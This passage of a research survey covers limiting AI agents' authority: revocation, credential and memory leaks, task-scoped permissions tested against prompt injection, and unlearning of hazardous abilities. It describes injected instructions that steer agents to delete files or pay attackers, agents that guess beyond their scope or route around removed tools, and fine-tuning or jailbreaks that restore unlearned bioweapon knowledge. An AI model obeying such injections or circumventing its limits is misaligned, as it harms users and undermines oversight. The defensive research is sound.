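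A more reliable design has the receiving service check authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change. By construction, this allowed no unauthorised changes, and it added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that takes about 50 milliseconds. Combining the check and the change is harder when one service holds the approval and another holds the record. The approval service can then issue a single-use reservation, a short lease that stays valid until it expires, even after revocation. Santos-Grueiro proves that if the reservation lasts for time τ and each clock is within ε of the true time, nobody can use it more than τ + 2ε after issue.

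The stop controls in agent software can also fail. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks, five of which can pause for human approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped one branch of the work while an action in a parallel branch went ahead, so a person who clicked "reject" could be too late. When Khan had models drive unmodified frameworks, this failure occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. It didn't occur in more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made changes one at a time. An external gate blocked the failures as long as every action went through it, and added about a millisecond per change, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

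### Copies of credentials

A secret can outlast its task if someone pastes it into a chat or a program prints it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that a key in a chat spreads to systems built to retain and retrieve text. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code, and found leaks or deliberate credential theft in 520 of them. Debug messages accounted for 73.5% of the accidental problems, because agent frameworks feed printed output back into the model's context, the text it works from.

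Deleting the visible copy of a credential often leaves others. Chen and colleagues found that secrets developers had removed from 107 original projects survived in more than 50 independent copies. Cancelling the credential at the service that accepts it makes every copy useless, even if nobody can find them all. It is safer still to keep the credential outside the model's context and have a separate program attach it to each approved request.

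### Information the agent has already read

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that ends a coding agent's temporary grants when the relevant part of the task finishes. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse ended grants, while an otherwise identical system without revocation allowed all 10. But PORTICO leaves the agent's context intact. If the assistant has read the payroll folder, ending its grant stops it from opening the folder again but doesn't remove the figures from the conversation.

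Starting a new conversation clears the context, but many agents also have long-term memory, which stores facts and summaries from one session for retrieval in another. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a test in which a model wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 conversation turns. Deleting a message does not delete the memories that the model wrote from it. One popular memory system, mem0, also saved the text of deleted memories in a history table.

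In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), deleting only an original record had no measurable benefit, because a summary still contained the information. Rebuilding the summary, deleting it or replacing it with a redaction marker all solved the problem. *ClawMMU* (2026) automates part of this by recording the sources of every memory. When an owner revokes a source, that source's counter increases, which invalidates everything derived from the source.

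Tracing copies doesn't catch information that someone can infer from other conversations. *MemCut* (2026) tested the deletion of 456 facts from agents' memories. Deleting the conversation that disclosed a fact, and everything derived from it, left 85–99% of the facts recoverable from the rest of the store. Searching for related entries and deleting them as well still left 48–86% recoverable. The assistant answered fewer questions correctly after the first deletion, so testing it through ordinary questions would have exaggerated how much information had been removed.

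Outdated permissions can survive in memory. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked agents to make decisions. Two systems returned both policies, one of them only after the researchers had turned off its default filter. In 43.1% of 1,620 trials with these two systems, agents took the action that the new policy forbade. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts reduced this to 37.2%, while filtering out revoked records reduced it to zero. But the filter works only if records are labelled accurately, and when the systems had to work out from ordinary text that a policy had changed, three of the five never marked the old one as revoked.

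### Taking back an ability

A developer that hosts a model can withdraw an ability because every request goes through the developer's servers. It can replace the model, switch off a module or close an account. The weights may still contain the ability, but customers can no longer reach it through the service.

Published weights are different because anyone who downloads them has a complete working copy. Taking down the download page stops new downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies. An issuer can cancel a leaked credential without finding the copies, because the credential is useful only while some service accepts it, but a downloaded model needs nothing from its developer to run. The developer could supply the weights with software that requires permission before running them, but the holder can use other software. A licence may entitle the developer to demand deletion,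 but it provides no technical means of deleting the copies.

A customer can also copy an ability from a hosted model by training a second model on its answers, which is called distillation. Closing the customer's account prevents further collection, but the second model retains whatever it has already learned. A person who has read a harmful answer likewise keeps the information.

Mistakes in a fixed capability profile are much harder to correct after the model is published. If a supplier discovers that its data filter missed a set of virology papers, it can replace a hosted model for everyone. With a published model, it can release a corrected version, but anyone who wants the ability the filter was meant to remove can keep the old one.

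## Experiments with agents whose permissions are limited to the task

A per-task grant can fail because the system lets an agent act outside it, or because it covers the wrong things. Experiments so far suggest that ordinary software can largely prevent agents from acting outside a grant. Choosing the right permissions is harder. Programs that choose them regularly leave out something the task needs, and the obvious remedy is to grant more than the task needs.

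Many of the experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools for jobs such as banking, travel booking and office work. Some of the text the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo measures how often the agent completes the user's task (utility) and how often the attacker succeeds. Both figures matter because an agent could avoid every attack by doing nothing.

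### One request under four credentials

Suppose a line planted in report.txt tells the assistant to delete the file. If a test only counts deleted files, it can't distinguish an assistant that ignored the line from one that tried to obey and lacked permission. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates the two cases with a method called paired replay:

1. The model receives the user's task and a list of tools, and requests the file or message it needs.
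2. The content comes back with an attacker's instruction in it.
3. The model makes its next request, and the test software records it exactly.
4. The software resets the environment and submits the recorded request under four different credentials, resetting again each time.

One credential is a broad token that permits any action on any resource. The other three permit only the actions and resources that the task needs. Of these three, one is a plain token, one also requires a secret key so that a thief can't use it, and one leaves the decision to a separate policy program.

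Replaying a single request matters because a language model's output is partly random. If the model made a new request for each credential, it might try to delete the file under one and only read it under another, and the comparison would reflect chance as well as permissions.

Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios, split evenly between files, calendars, mail and payments, and ran each one ten times on five small models. The table leaves out a few runs in which the model gave an invalid answer or never reached the planted text.

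| Model | Requests outside the task | Carried out with the broad token | Carried out with any narrow credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 of 1,280 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 of 1,280 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 of 1,267 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 of 1,277 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 of 1,270 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

The zeros count only what the service carried out. The models made the same 2,054 requests outside the task under every credential, so narrow permissions made no model harder to fool. Even with the broad token, 405 of the requests failed for unrelated reasons, so those failures can't be credited to narrow permissions.

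Hagverdiyev expected the zeros, because a service that correctly compares each request with a list will refuse anything that isn't on it. A researcher had written the list for every scenario in advance, so the experiment never tested a list that was too long or too short, and it's unsurprising that the service refused no legitimate requests.

After each refusal, the model got one more try. Its next step was acceptable in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but doing nothing counted as acceptable, and the experiment did not measure whether the model finished the task. A smaller test on six AgentDojo tasks did measure task completion. With planted instructions, the attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs under broad permissions and none under narrow ones. The model completed the task in only 5 of 24 runs under broad permissions and 6 of 24 under narrow ones, so the test provides little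 evidence about whether narrow permissions hinder a competent agent.

### How IntentCap builds and checks a lease

A list of permitted actions and resources may not stop an attacker who changes only a detail of a permitted action. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open one issue in a named GitHub project. Hidden text in a PDF tells the agent to open the issue in the attacker's project instead, which would still involve the right tool and the right operation.

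Their system, IntentCap, controls which source may supply each part of a request:

1. It labels every piece of text by origin: the user, the workflow instructions, a tool's description, or the output of a tool.
2. It works out the most the agent may do from the user's own selections, which here are two files, one project and one issue.
3. A language model drafts a short lease for one operation, with a limited number of uses. The project name must come from the user, while the PDFs may supply only the contents of the tables and the text of the issue.
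4. A deterministic program, which always gives the same answer for the same input, checks where each value came from. It also checks that the lease is no wider than the user's authority. If both checks pass, it lets the call through and counts the use.

If the draft names the attacker's project, the program rejects it because that name isn't among the user's selections. As long as the labels are correct, an attacker gains nothing by fooling the language model that drafts the lease. Text that a user pastes from elsewhere is hard to label, so IntentCap doesn't let it supply a destination or an approval.

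Zheng and colleagues tested the checker on events from four benchmarks, including AgentDojo. It wrongly accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events, and the leases covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate test. When the researchers merged the four kinds of source into one, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. The checker therefore depends on the source labels, but Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested attacks on the labelling. They also replayed events instead of running agents under attack, so the tests did not measure how many tasks an agent would complete with IntentCap in place.

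### How ToolFence builds a plan and extends it

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, tested a similar idea with live agents. Their system makes a plan before the agent has read any outside content:

1. A separate language model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, and nothing else. It writes a plan of permitted calls.
2. Each entry in the plan specifies a tool, its permitted effect, a number of uses and a rule for each argument. The rule can require a value from the user's request, require a value from a particular tool's output, or leave the choice to the agent.
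3. Before each call, a deterministic program checks the tool, the arguments, the stage of the task and the remaining uses.
4. If the plan doesn't cover a call, another isolated language model judges whether the task needs it. If it approves, ToolFence adds a narrow entry, and the agent must propose the call again and pass the same check.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay. The plan contains one entry:

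`send_money(recipient = BillPay, amount = 100), uses = 1`

The agent then reads an email with an instruction to pay Mallory. The agent may try to do so, but the email can't change the entry, so the payment fails. A second payment to BillPay would fail too, because the entry allows only one.

On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced successful attacks from 21.2% to zero. When there was no attack, the agent completed 64.3% of tasks with ToolFence and 66.3% without it. Under attack, it completed 62.1% with ToolFence and 55.2% without it. CaMeL, an earlier system that runs each task through a custom interpreter, also stopped every attack but completed only 43.1% of tasks when there was no attack. Tasks took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as with no defence, and almost 13 times as long with CaMeL.

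Li and colleagues also tested ToolFence with parts removed, using a different benchmark and Llama 3.3 70B. Without the rules on arguments, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the ability to extend the plan, the attack success rate stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 35.8% of tasks under attack, down from 44.3% and below the 40.1% it completed with no defence. The initial plan was safe, but it left out steps that the tasks turned out to need.

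Another experiment measured how much each restriction contributes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a grant that named only the tool let through 89% of unauthorised calls. Restricting the source of the arguments reduced this to 85%, restricting the stage of the task reduced it to 45%, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to 6%. The two large drops occurred partly because the researchers had added test calls that came at the wrong stage or exceeded the permitted number of uses.

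### PAuth, Progent and related systems

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) move the check to the services that receive an agent's calls. They argue that finer OAuth permissions wouldn't fit a task, because a user may say "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", and the amount depends on a balance the agent hasn't looked up yet.

In the PAuth system, each service receives the user's task and uses a language model once to write a formula for the call it should expect. Here Chase expects a payment to Citi of a quarter of the Citi balance. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. It asks the user before paying $101 or paying anyone else.

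PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate test tasks without asking the user, and it asked for permission before allowing any of the 634 altered calls. Hagverdiyev notes that the 100 tasks were refined versions, that PAuth accepted only 71 of the originals without asking, and that a user who approves requests without reading them could still let an attack through.

Progent, a system from 2025, enforces rules about tool names and arguments. According to Hagverdiyev, a language model writes and updates the rules, and an automated check requires approval for any change that loosens them. In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Progent with their own system. Agents with full access carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of AgentDojo's attack cases, compared with 20.5% under Progent. These figures may underrate Progent, because Luo, Shen and colleagues wrote the rule templates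 it used.

Two related systems also restrict agents' tool use. Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, which verifies tool descriptions in advance and then filters the available tools at each step. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) mentions MiniScope, which enforces least privilege for tool-calling agents.

The table shows security and utility results side by side. The systems were tested too differently to rank. Progent's utility figures are averages over AgentDojo and two other benchmarks.

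| System | Test | Security result | Utility result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagverdiyev's narrow permissions | 6 AgentDojo tasks, 24 runs per setting | Attacks fell from 11 runs to 0 | 6 runs completed under attack, against 5 with broad permissions |
| IntentCap | Replayed events | 0 of 3,746 wrongly accepted | All 3,813 legitimate actions covered |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo with Qwen3-max | Attacks fell from 21.2% to 0% | Fell from 66.3% to 64.3% |
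| PAuth | 100 tasks and 634 altered calls | All 634 sent to the user | 100 refined tasks accepted without a question, or 71 of the originals |
| Progent, as Luo and colleagues ran it | AgentDojo attack cases | High-risk actions fell from 58.2% to 20.5% | Fell from 79.4% to 76.3% |

### Predicting permissions from a task description

All these systems depend on a good account of what the task requires. Noyan tested how well a program can produce one from the task description alone.

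The test data came from Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, which presents 600 artificial tasks for six departments of an invented company. Each task has a label that lists which of 15 permissions it needs at minimum. Human reviewers checked a sample of 60 tasks and, after settling differences, agreed with the labels almost completely. Noyan then trained RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

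Noyan scores the danger of a grant by adding up points for its permissions. The four high-risk permissions count for 3 points each, the eight medium-risk ones for 2 and the three low-risk ones for 1, so granting all 15 scores 31. A method reduces this "attack surface" by withholding permissions.

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to add today's exchange rates from the web to a report on the company's sales database. The task needs database_read and http_request, which count 3 points each. The analyst's department has a role limit of 22 points. In the table, a third permission, email_read, is assumed to count 2 points.

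| Grant | Points | Attack surface closed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 | 0% | Task can proceed with 25 surplus points |
| Everything the department's role allows | 22 | 29% | Task can proceed with 16 surplus points |
| The two permissions needed, plus email_read | 8 | 74% | Task can proceed with 2 surplus points |
| The two permissions needed | 6 | 81% | Task can proceed with no surplus |
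| database_read only | 3 | 90% | Agent can't fetch the exchange rates |

A grant too narrow for the task to be completed gets the best security score, because the score rises with every permission withheld, including those the task needs. Noyan acknowledges this and says that readers must consider the score together with the share of tasks denied a permission they needed.

On the 100 test tasks, role limits alone removed 27.9% of the attack surface. The classifier alone removed 84.2%, but it denied at least one necessary permission on 21% of tasks. Using both removed 84.4% and raised the share of tasks missing a necessary permission to 23%. The 0.2-point gain came entirely from two tasks where the role limit removed a permission the task required.

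### The trade between granting too much and too little

A classifier gives each permission a confidence score and grants it if the score passes a threshold. Lower thresholds produce fewer missing permissions and more surplus ones. Noyan tried six settings with RoBERTa-large and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that received only six examples. The table shows three of them. Surplus is the average number of unneeded points per task.

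| Setting | RoBERTa surplus | Tasks with every permission they needed | Haiku surplus | Tasks with every permission they needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.42 | 73% | 0.67 | 78% |
| Recommended | 0.53 | 79% | 0.91 | 86% |
| Loose | 0.97 | 84% | 2.88 | 90% |

The central difficulty with per-task grants is that loosening them lets more tasks proceed but also grants more permissions that the tasks don't need. Moving RoBERTa from the strict to the loose setting let another 11 in every 100 tasks proceed but more than doubled the surplus permissions. The same change let another 12 proceed with Haiku but more than quadrupled the surplus. Before the tests, Noyan had set two requirements for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission, and precision (roughly, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) should be at least 0.90. Neither model met both requirements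 at any setting.

The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An extra permission does no harm until somebody misuses it, while a missing one interrupts work immediately. A company might accept many interruptions from an agent that handles payroll, but a 21% interruption rate would be intolerable for one that drafts meeting notes.

Results can also improve without a better classifier. Noyan replaced the classifier's decision about external email with a fixed list of when to allow it, which reduced the share of tasks with a missing permission from 21% to 18% and improved precision. The database_read permission covered both harmless and sensitive data and accounted for 34% of the surplus risk. Splitting it into narrower permissions could help, though Noyan hasn't tested this.

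Fixed rules can also block legitimate tasks. Noyan banned certain pairs of permissions, such as reading uploaded files together with making web requests. When the rules applied to role limits without the classifier, they reduced the points in three departments' limits by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the banned pair.

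An agent that lacks a permission can ask the user for it, but users rarely refuse. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted about 93% of permission requests. Anthropic then added a mode in which a model judges the requests instead. That model missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) summarises an independent test of one product's automatic approval, in which the product approved most actions outside the task.

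### Finding out which tools a task needs

Luo and colleagues take a more experimental approach. Their system, PRISM, removes a tool and measures how often the agent can still complete the task. The necessity of a tool is the difference between the two success rates:

necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without the tool)

In one example, an agent had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It started with 47 tools and succeeded 93% of the time. Removing the tool that reads cloud files reduced its success rate to 5%, and removing the one that creates issues reduced it to 8%. Removing the terminal made no clear difference, although the agent had used it in 31% of runs. Without it, the agent read a copy of the logs in cloud storage. A system that based permissions on past use would have kept a powerful tool that the task didn't need.

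Testing every combination of tools would take too long, so PRISM trains a model to estimate the results of untested combinations. It then groups similar tasks into roles and assigns each new task to a role based on its description. These roles are narrower than a job-wide role but broader than a separate grant for every task. Across three benchmarks, PRISM created an average of 6.7 roles with 9.9 tools each, compared with 45.7 tools under full access.

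Agents completed 78.2% of tasks with these roles and 79.4% with full access, a difference that was not statistically significant. They carried out a high-risk action in 6.1% of AgentDojo's attack cases, down from 58.2%. PRISM still involves a tradeoff between safety and utility. When Luo and colleagues varied its failure tolerance, the success rate ranged from 76.4% to 79.1%, and the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach rose with it, from 14.2% to 21.8%.

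PRISM does better than Noyan's classifier at keeping tasks running, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. PRISM tested the tasks in advance, with 512 runs per benchmark, while Noyan's classifier was given only the description of a new task. PRISM's estimates also assume that future tasks will resemble the ones it tested.

Removing permissions one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the assistant needs report.txt, which is available both on the shared drive and as an email attachment. It needs access to either the drive or the mailbox, but removing one permission at a time would make both seem unnecessary. *Aletheia* (2026) uses single removals to find unnecessary permissions in coding agents' rules, and warns that such tests don't show that all of them can be removed at once. A failed run also doesn't prove that the removed permission is necessary.

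A task may have several minimal sets of permissions that can't be ranked by size alone. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. It found more than one minimal set for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and for 3.2% of Google tasks. The alternatives always permitted different operations. Somebody therefore has to decide which surplus access is less dangerous, because the principle of least privilege doesn't settle that choice.

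### Agents that set their own permissions

An agent could also choose its own permissions before starting work. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests this with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic command-line tasks that is unrelated to the PAuth test set of the same name. The model examines the instruction and the files, then specifies which files the agent may read, change or run. Programs check whether the task can still be completed and whether attacks succeed. According to the summary in *From Procedures to Permissions*, coding agents often omitted permissions they needed and added others they didn't. One agent can make both mistakes, so telling it to be more cautious or more generous won't fix both.

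Training can reduce the errors. *From Procedures to Permissions* used agent skills (add-on packages of instructions and code) to create examples of which tools and files each step requires. It then trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to assign permissions to helper agents. The precision of the model's file permissions rose from 35.4% to 59.5%, and that of its tool permissions from 59.9% to 73.3%. Overall task success rose from 45.0% to 56.6%. Better training can therefore improve both safety and utility, although about two-fifths of the file access this model granted was still unnecessary.

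Skills themselves can use more access than a task needs. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that records periods of focused work and charts them. When a user asks to see the past week, the skill also collects the computer's command history and sends data to an outside Telegram account. Sending the chart there might be fine if the user had asked for it, so judging the action requires knowing the task.

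SkillScope looks for suspicious actions in a skill and generates tasks that would trigger them. It runs each task with and without the action, and a language model judges whether the user's request authorised the action and whether the task succeeded without it. SkillScope reports an action as excessive if it was unauthorised or unnecessary. It found such actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or about 10%.

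SkillScope can rewrite a skill so that an action occurs only when the user's task calls for it. This reduced excessive actions by 88.56%, and every task in the test still worked. But SkillScope generates the test tasks from the skill, and real users may ask for things those tasks don't cover.

Real requests are often vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave incomplete instructions to five combinations of coding agent and model. In 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, the agent crossed at least one boundary on what it should do. The agents mostly guessed what the user meant instead of stopping. PAuth assumes that the user has already given a clear task. Sharma and colleagues suggest having the agent restate its interpretation for the user to confirm, which could prevent some wrong guesses but gives the user another question to answer.

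### Harm inside the grant

Even a perfectly chosen grant permits some harmful actions. In an early trial, Hagverdiyev saw an agent make a legitimate payment twice. The action and the account were permitted, and the credential had no limit on the number of payments. ToolFence would catch the second payment because it counts uses.

A program that checks where a value came from can't detect that the user has already been deceived. In one AgentDojo task, the user's own request named the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". ToolFence requires the recipient to match a value from a trusted source, and the user's request counted as one. All five unauthorised calls that got past ToolFence's full set of restrictions in the grant experiment came from this task.

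PRISM's remaining failures were mostly in tasks that required permission to change something. The earlier example of a message asking a colleague to forward the payroll file raises the same difficulty. That attack stays within the grant, so a test that counts only actions outside the grant would record it as a success for the defence.

### Long tasks

Most of the tests involve short tasks whose requirements are fairly clear at the start. Santos-Grueiro gives a coding example where the requirements change. An agent changes a time limit in one file, then discovers that it must change a second file to match. PORTICO, the system that withdraws access between stages of a task, can give the agent access to the second file for that stage, but only if somebody listed the file in advance as one the agent might need. The agent can request an item on the list but can't add to it.

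ToolFence lets another model approve permissions that a task unexpectedly needs, which makes it more flexible but also lets attackers exploit the approval step. Li and colleagues tested this with AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks that spread instructions over several records, so that each step can look like a normal part of the job. ToolFence reduced successful attacks from 76.3% to 29.4% with Qwen3-max, and from 82.1% to 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. These were the lowest rates among the defences they tested, but much higher than the 0% ToolFence achieved on AgentDojo. In some cases, the reviewing model approved permissions that were too broad because the planted records made them seem necessary.

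Strict limits can also make a long task impossible, and a researcher may then blame the agent for failing. *Permission Denied* (2026) guards against this by running a known solution under the strictest policy before judging any agent. If no solution can comply with the policy, the grant caused the failure. Noyan compared lists of permissions and never ran an agent, so that study can't separate failures caused by the grant from those caused by the agent.

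### Stronger models

Few of these experiments used the most capable models. Hagverdiyev's main results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. An additional trial with larger hosted models was incomplete and produced no harmful requests to replay. Luo and colleagues used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-max, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

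A stronger model shouldn't change the result of a correct permission check, because the service compares every request with the grant in the same way, whichever model sends it. But it could change almost everything else the experiments measured. It may resist more planted instructions, recover better from a refusal, and find more ways to reach a goal with the permissions it has. In PRISM's log-reading example, the agent lost access to the terminal and found the same information in cloud storage. This ability to find alternatives lets a company grant fewer tools without stopping legitimate work, but a misaligned agent could use it to get around the limits.

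## Fine-tuning and elicitation tests on abilities suppressed after training

Task-limited permissions don't stop a customer who wants help with a pathogen, so a supplier may try to remove virology from the finished model by unlearning. This takes much less work than filtering the training data. In the experiments in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025), unlearning required labels for less than 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas a filter has to sort all of it. But an unlearned model can still have the answers in its weights even if it fails every virology question.

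### How unlearning works

The developer collects two sets of text. The forget set shows the unwanted ability, and the retain set shows abilities the model should keep. One common method, gradient difference, fine-tunes the model to minimise

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L_forget is its average prediction error on the forget set, and L_retain is its average prediction error on the retain set. The error on each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The minus sign makes training increase the error on the forget set, and α sets how strongly training protects performance on the retain set.

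Suppose the model gives the correct next word in a virology paper a probability of 0.9, which is an error of about 0.1. Unlearning might lower the probability to 0.01, which is an error of 4.6. The objective rewards that change whether the weights lose the fact or keep it and block it just before the output.

Another method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), changes the model's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers. It pushes the activations in chosen layers towards a random direction on forget-set text and keeps them close to their original values on retain-set text. A third method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible words when it reads forget-set text.

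### Absent abilities and hidden ones

An ability is absent if nothing in the weights would help the model regain it. It is suppressed if the weights still contain it but something keeps it from showing. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make this precise for single facts. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose the year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning truly removes the fact, the final weights should come out the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

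I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, U is the unlearning procedure and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Lee and colleagues showed that a model's answers aren't enough to determine whether this condition holds. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave nearly identical outputs on text in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 more steps, the imitator learned it much faster than the English-only model. A fresh network trained to imitate the same outputs was about as slow as the English-only model. So the bilingual model had kept some ability in Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

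This suggests testing whether the unlearned model outperforms a model that was never taught the ability after both are trained on the same data. For a large commercial model, though, creating the comparison model would require a second full training run.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger found a way to do without the second model:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
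2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Divide them at random into two groups, T and V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.

Training on T gives the model no information about V, just as learning the year of one shipwreck doesn't help anyone date an unrelated treaty. If the model gets better at V, the answers must already have been in the weights, and training on T only undid whatever was hiding them. A simpler relearning test would train the model on the forgotten facts and then ask about the same facts, but correct answers would prove little because the training might have taught them again.

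Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Some facts were dates. Others came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. They unlearned the facts as ordinary prose but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. They measured the result as

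recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training)

For facts learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method tested, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Guessing inflates this figure a little. If the original model scores 75% on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 33%. But a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 66%, far above guessing.

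On the dates, most of the forgotten answers were still recoverable even when RMU was strong enough to cut retained accuracy to 25%.

The results were different for facts the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on the birthdays of invented people, then used unlearning methods to remove them. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference and after a method that trains on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after training on T, so these two methods may have removed nearly all the birthday information. Facts added by fine-tuning seem easier to remove, so researchers who test unlearning only on such facts will probably overrate it.

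The test can prove that a fact was hidden but not that it is gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts (T) might not recover the others (V). Deeb and Roger tested a milder case with a model that hid some people's birthdays but still gave others'. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. A more serious limit is that the test needs facts that are independent of each other. Nobody can divide programming into parts so that learning one doesn't help with the rest, and much of what makes a virologist dangerous is skill of that kind.

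### How little training reverses unlearning

Recovering an unlearned ability often doesn't require training on the forgotten material. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, several methods recovered most of the supposedly unlearned abilities, including fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples. Carefully applied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, also worked, so customers who can only query a model may be able to recover these abilities too. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that one intervention on a model's activations brought its WMDP biology score back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, without changing any weights. It also reports the conclusion that unlearning is about as robust as ordinary safety fine-tuning.

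Training on public text can be enough to restore suppressed abilities. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that had undergone unlearning on public medical articles, after which it gave out harmful knowledge about bioweapons. Another model, trained on general information about the Harry Potter books, recited passages it was supposed to have forgotten.

Some of this could be legitimate inference, because it's hard to say what a language model should still know about bioweapons after reading ordinary biology. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, avoided this problem by using small image classifiers. They had a classifier unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because any competent classifier recognises a typical aeroplane, whether or not it trained on that picture. The models were small enough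 for the researchers to also train one from scratch without the 500 pictures.

After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was around 50%, close to that of the model trained from scratch. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on only the retained pictures. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the accuracy of the model trained from scratch did not change. The fine-tuning included no forgotten pictures, so the unlearned models must have kept what they had learned from them.

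*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines which harmless data can restore knowledge a model was trained to forget. Earlier researchers had attributed the effect to shared subject matter, but they had trained for more steps on the more relevant datasets. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the steps, most of the difference between datasets disappeared. In one case, "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about the forgotten topic.

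They then compared training on related subject matter with training on similarly worded questions, using a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors. The model had to forget 10 of them and was tested on whether it could still produce their full names. Training on other facts about the same 10 authors, such as their birthplaces, did relatively little. Training on questions of the form "What is the full name of the author born in ...?" about different authors restored the forgotten names much more effectively. With one method, after 50 unlearning steps, training on other facts recovered nothing, while training on similarly worded questions needed only a few updates to recover the names.

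Yoon and colleagues attribute this to a sentence pattern repeated throughout the forget set ("The full name of the author is ..."). The model had mostly learned to avoid the pattern rather than the name at the end of it, so any text with the same pattern brought back both. When they paraphrased the forget set into varied forms before unlearning, the names didn't return in tests after 50 unlearning steps, and the model lost less of its other knowledge. The model had learned about these authors through fine-tuning, so paraphrasing may work less well on knowledge from pre-training.

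Researchers disagree about how readily fine-tuning on unrelated data restores forgotten knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples related to the forgotten topic restored the knowledge fully, and cybersecurity samples restored biology knowledge, but irrelevant samples failed. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), some models looked robust when trained on retained data alone, but recovered most of the forgotten content once the training data included some of that content. A learning rate that was too low recovered nothing, and one that was too high ruined the model. A developer who tests one harmless dataset at one setting and sees no recovery has therefore learned little. With enough training, the knowledge returned under every unlearning method in that study, and the methods differed only in how much training this took.

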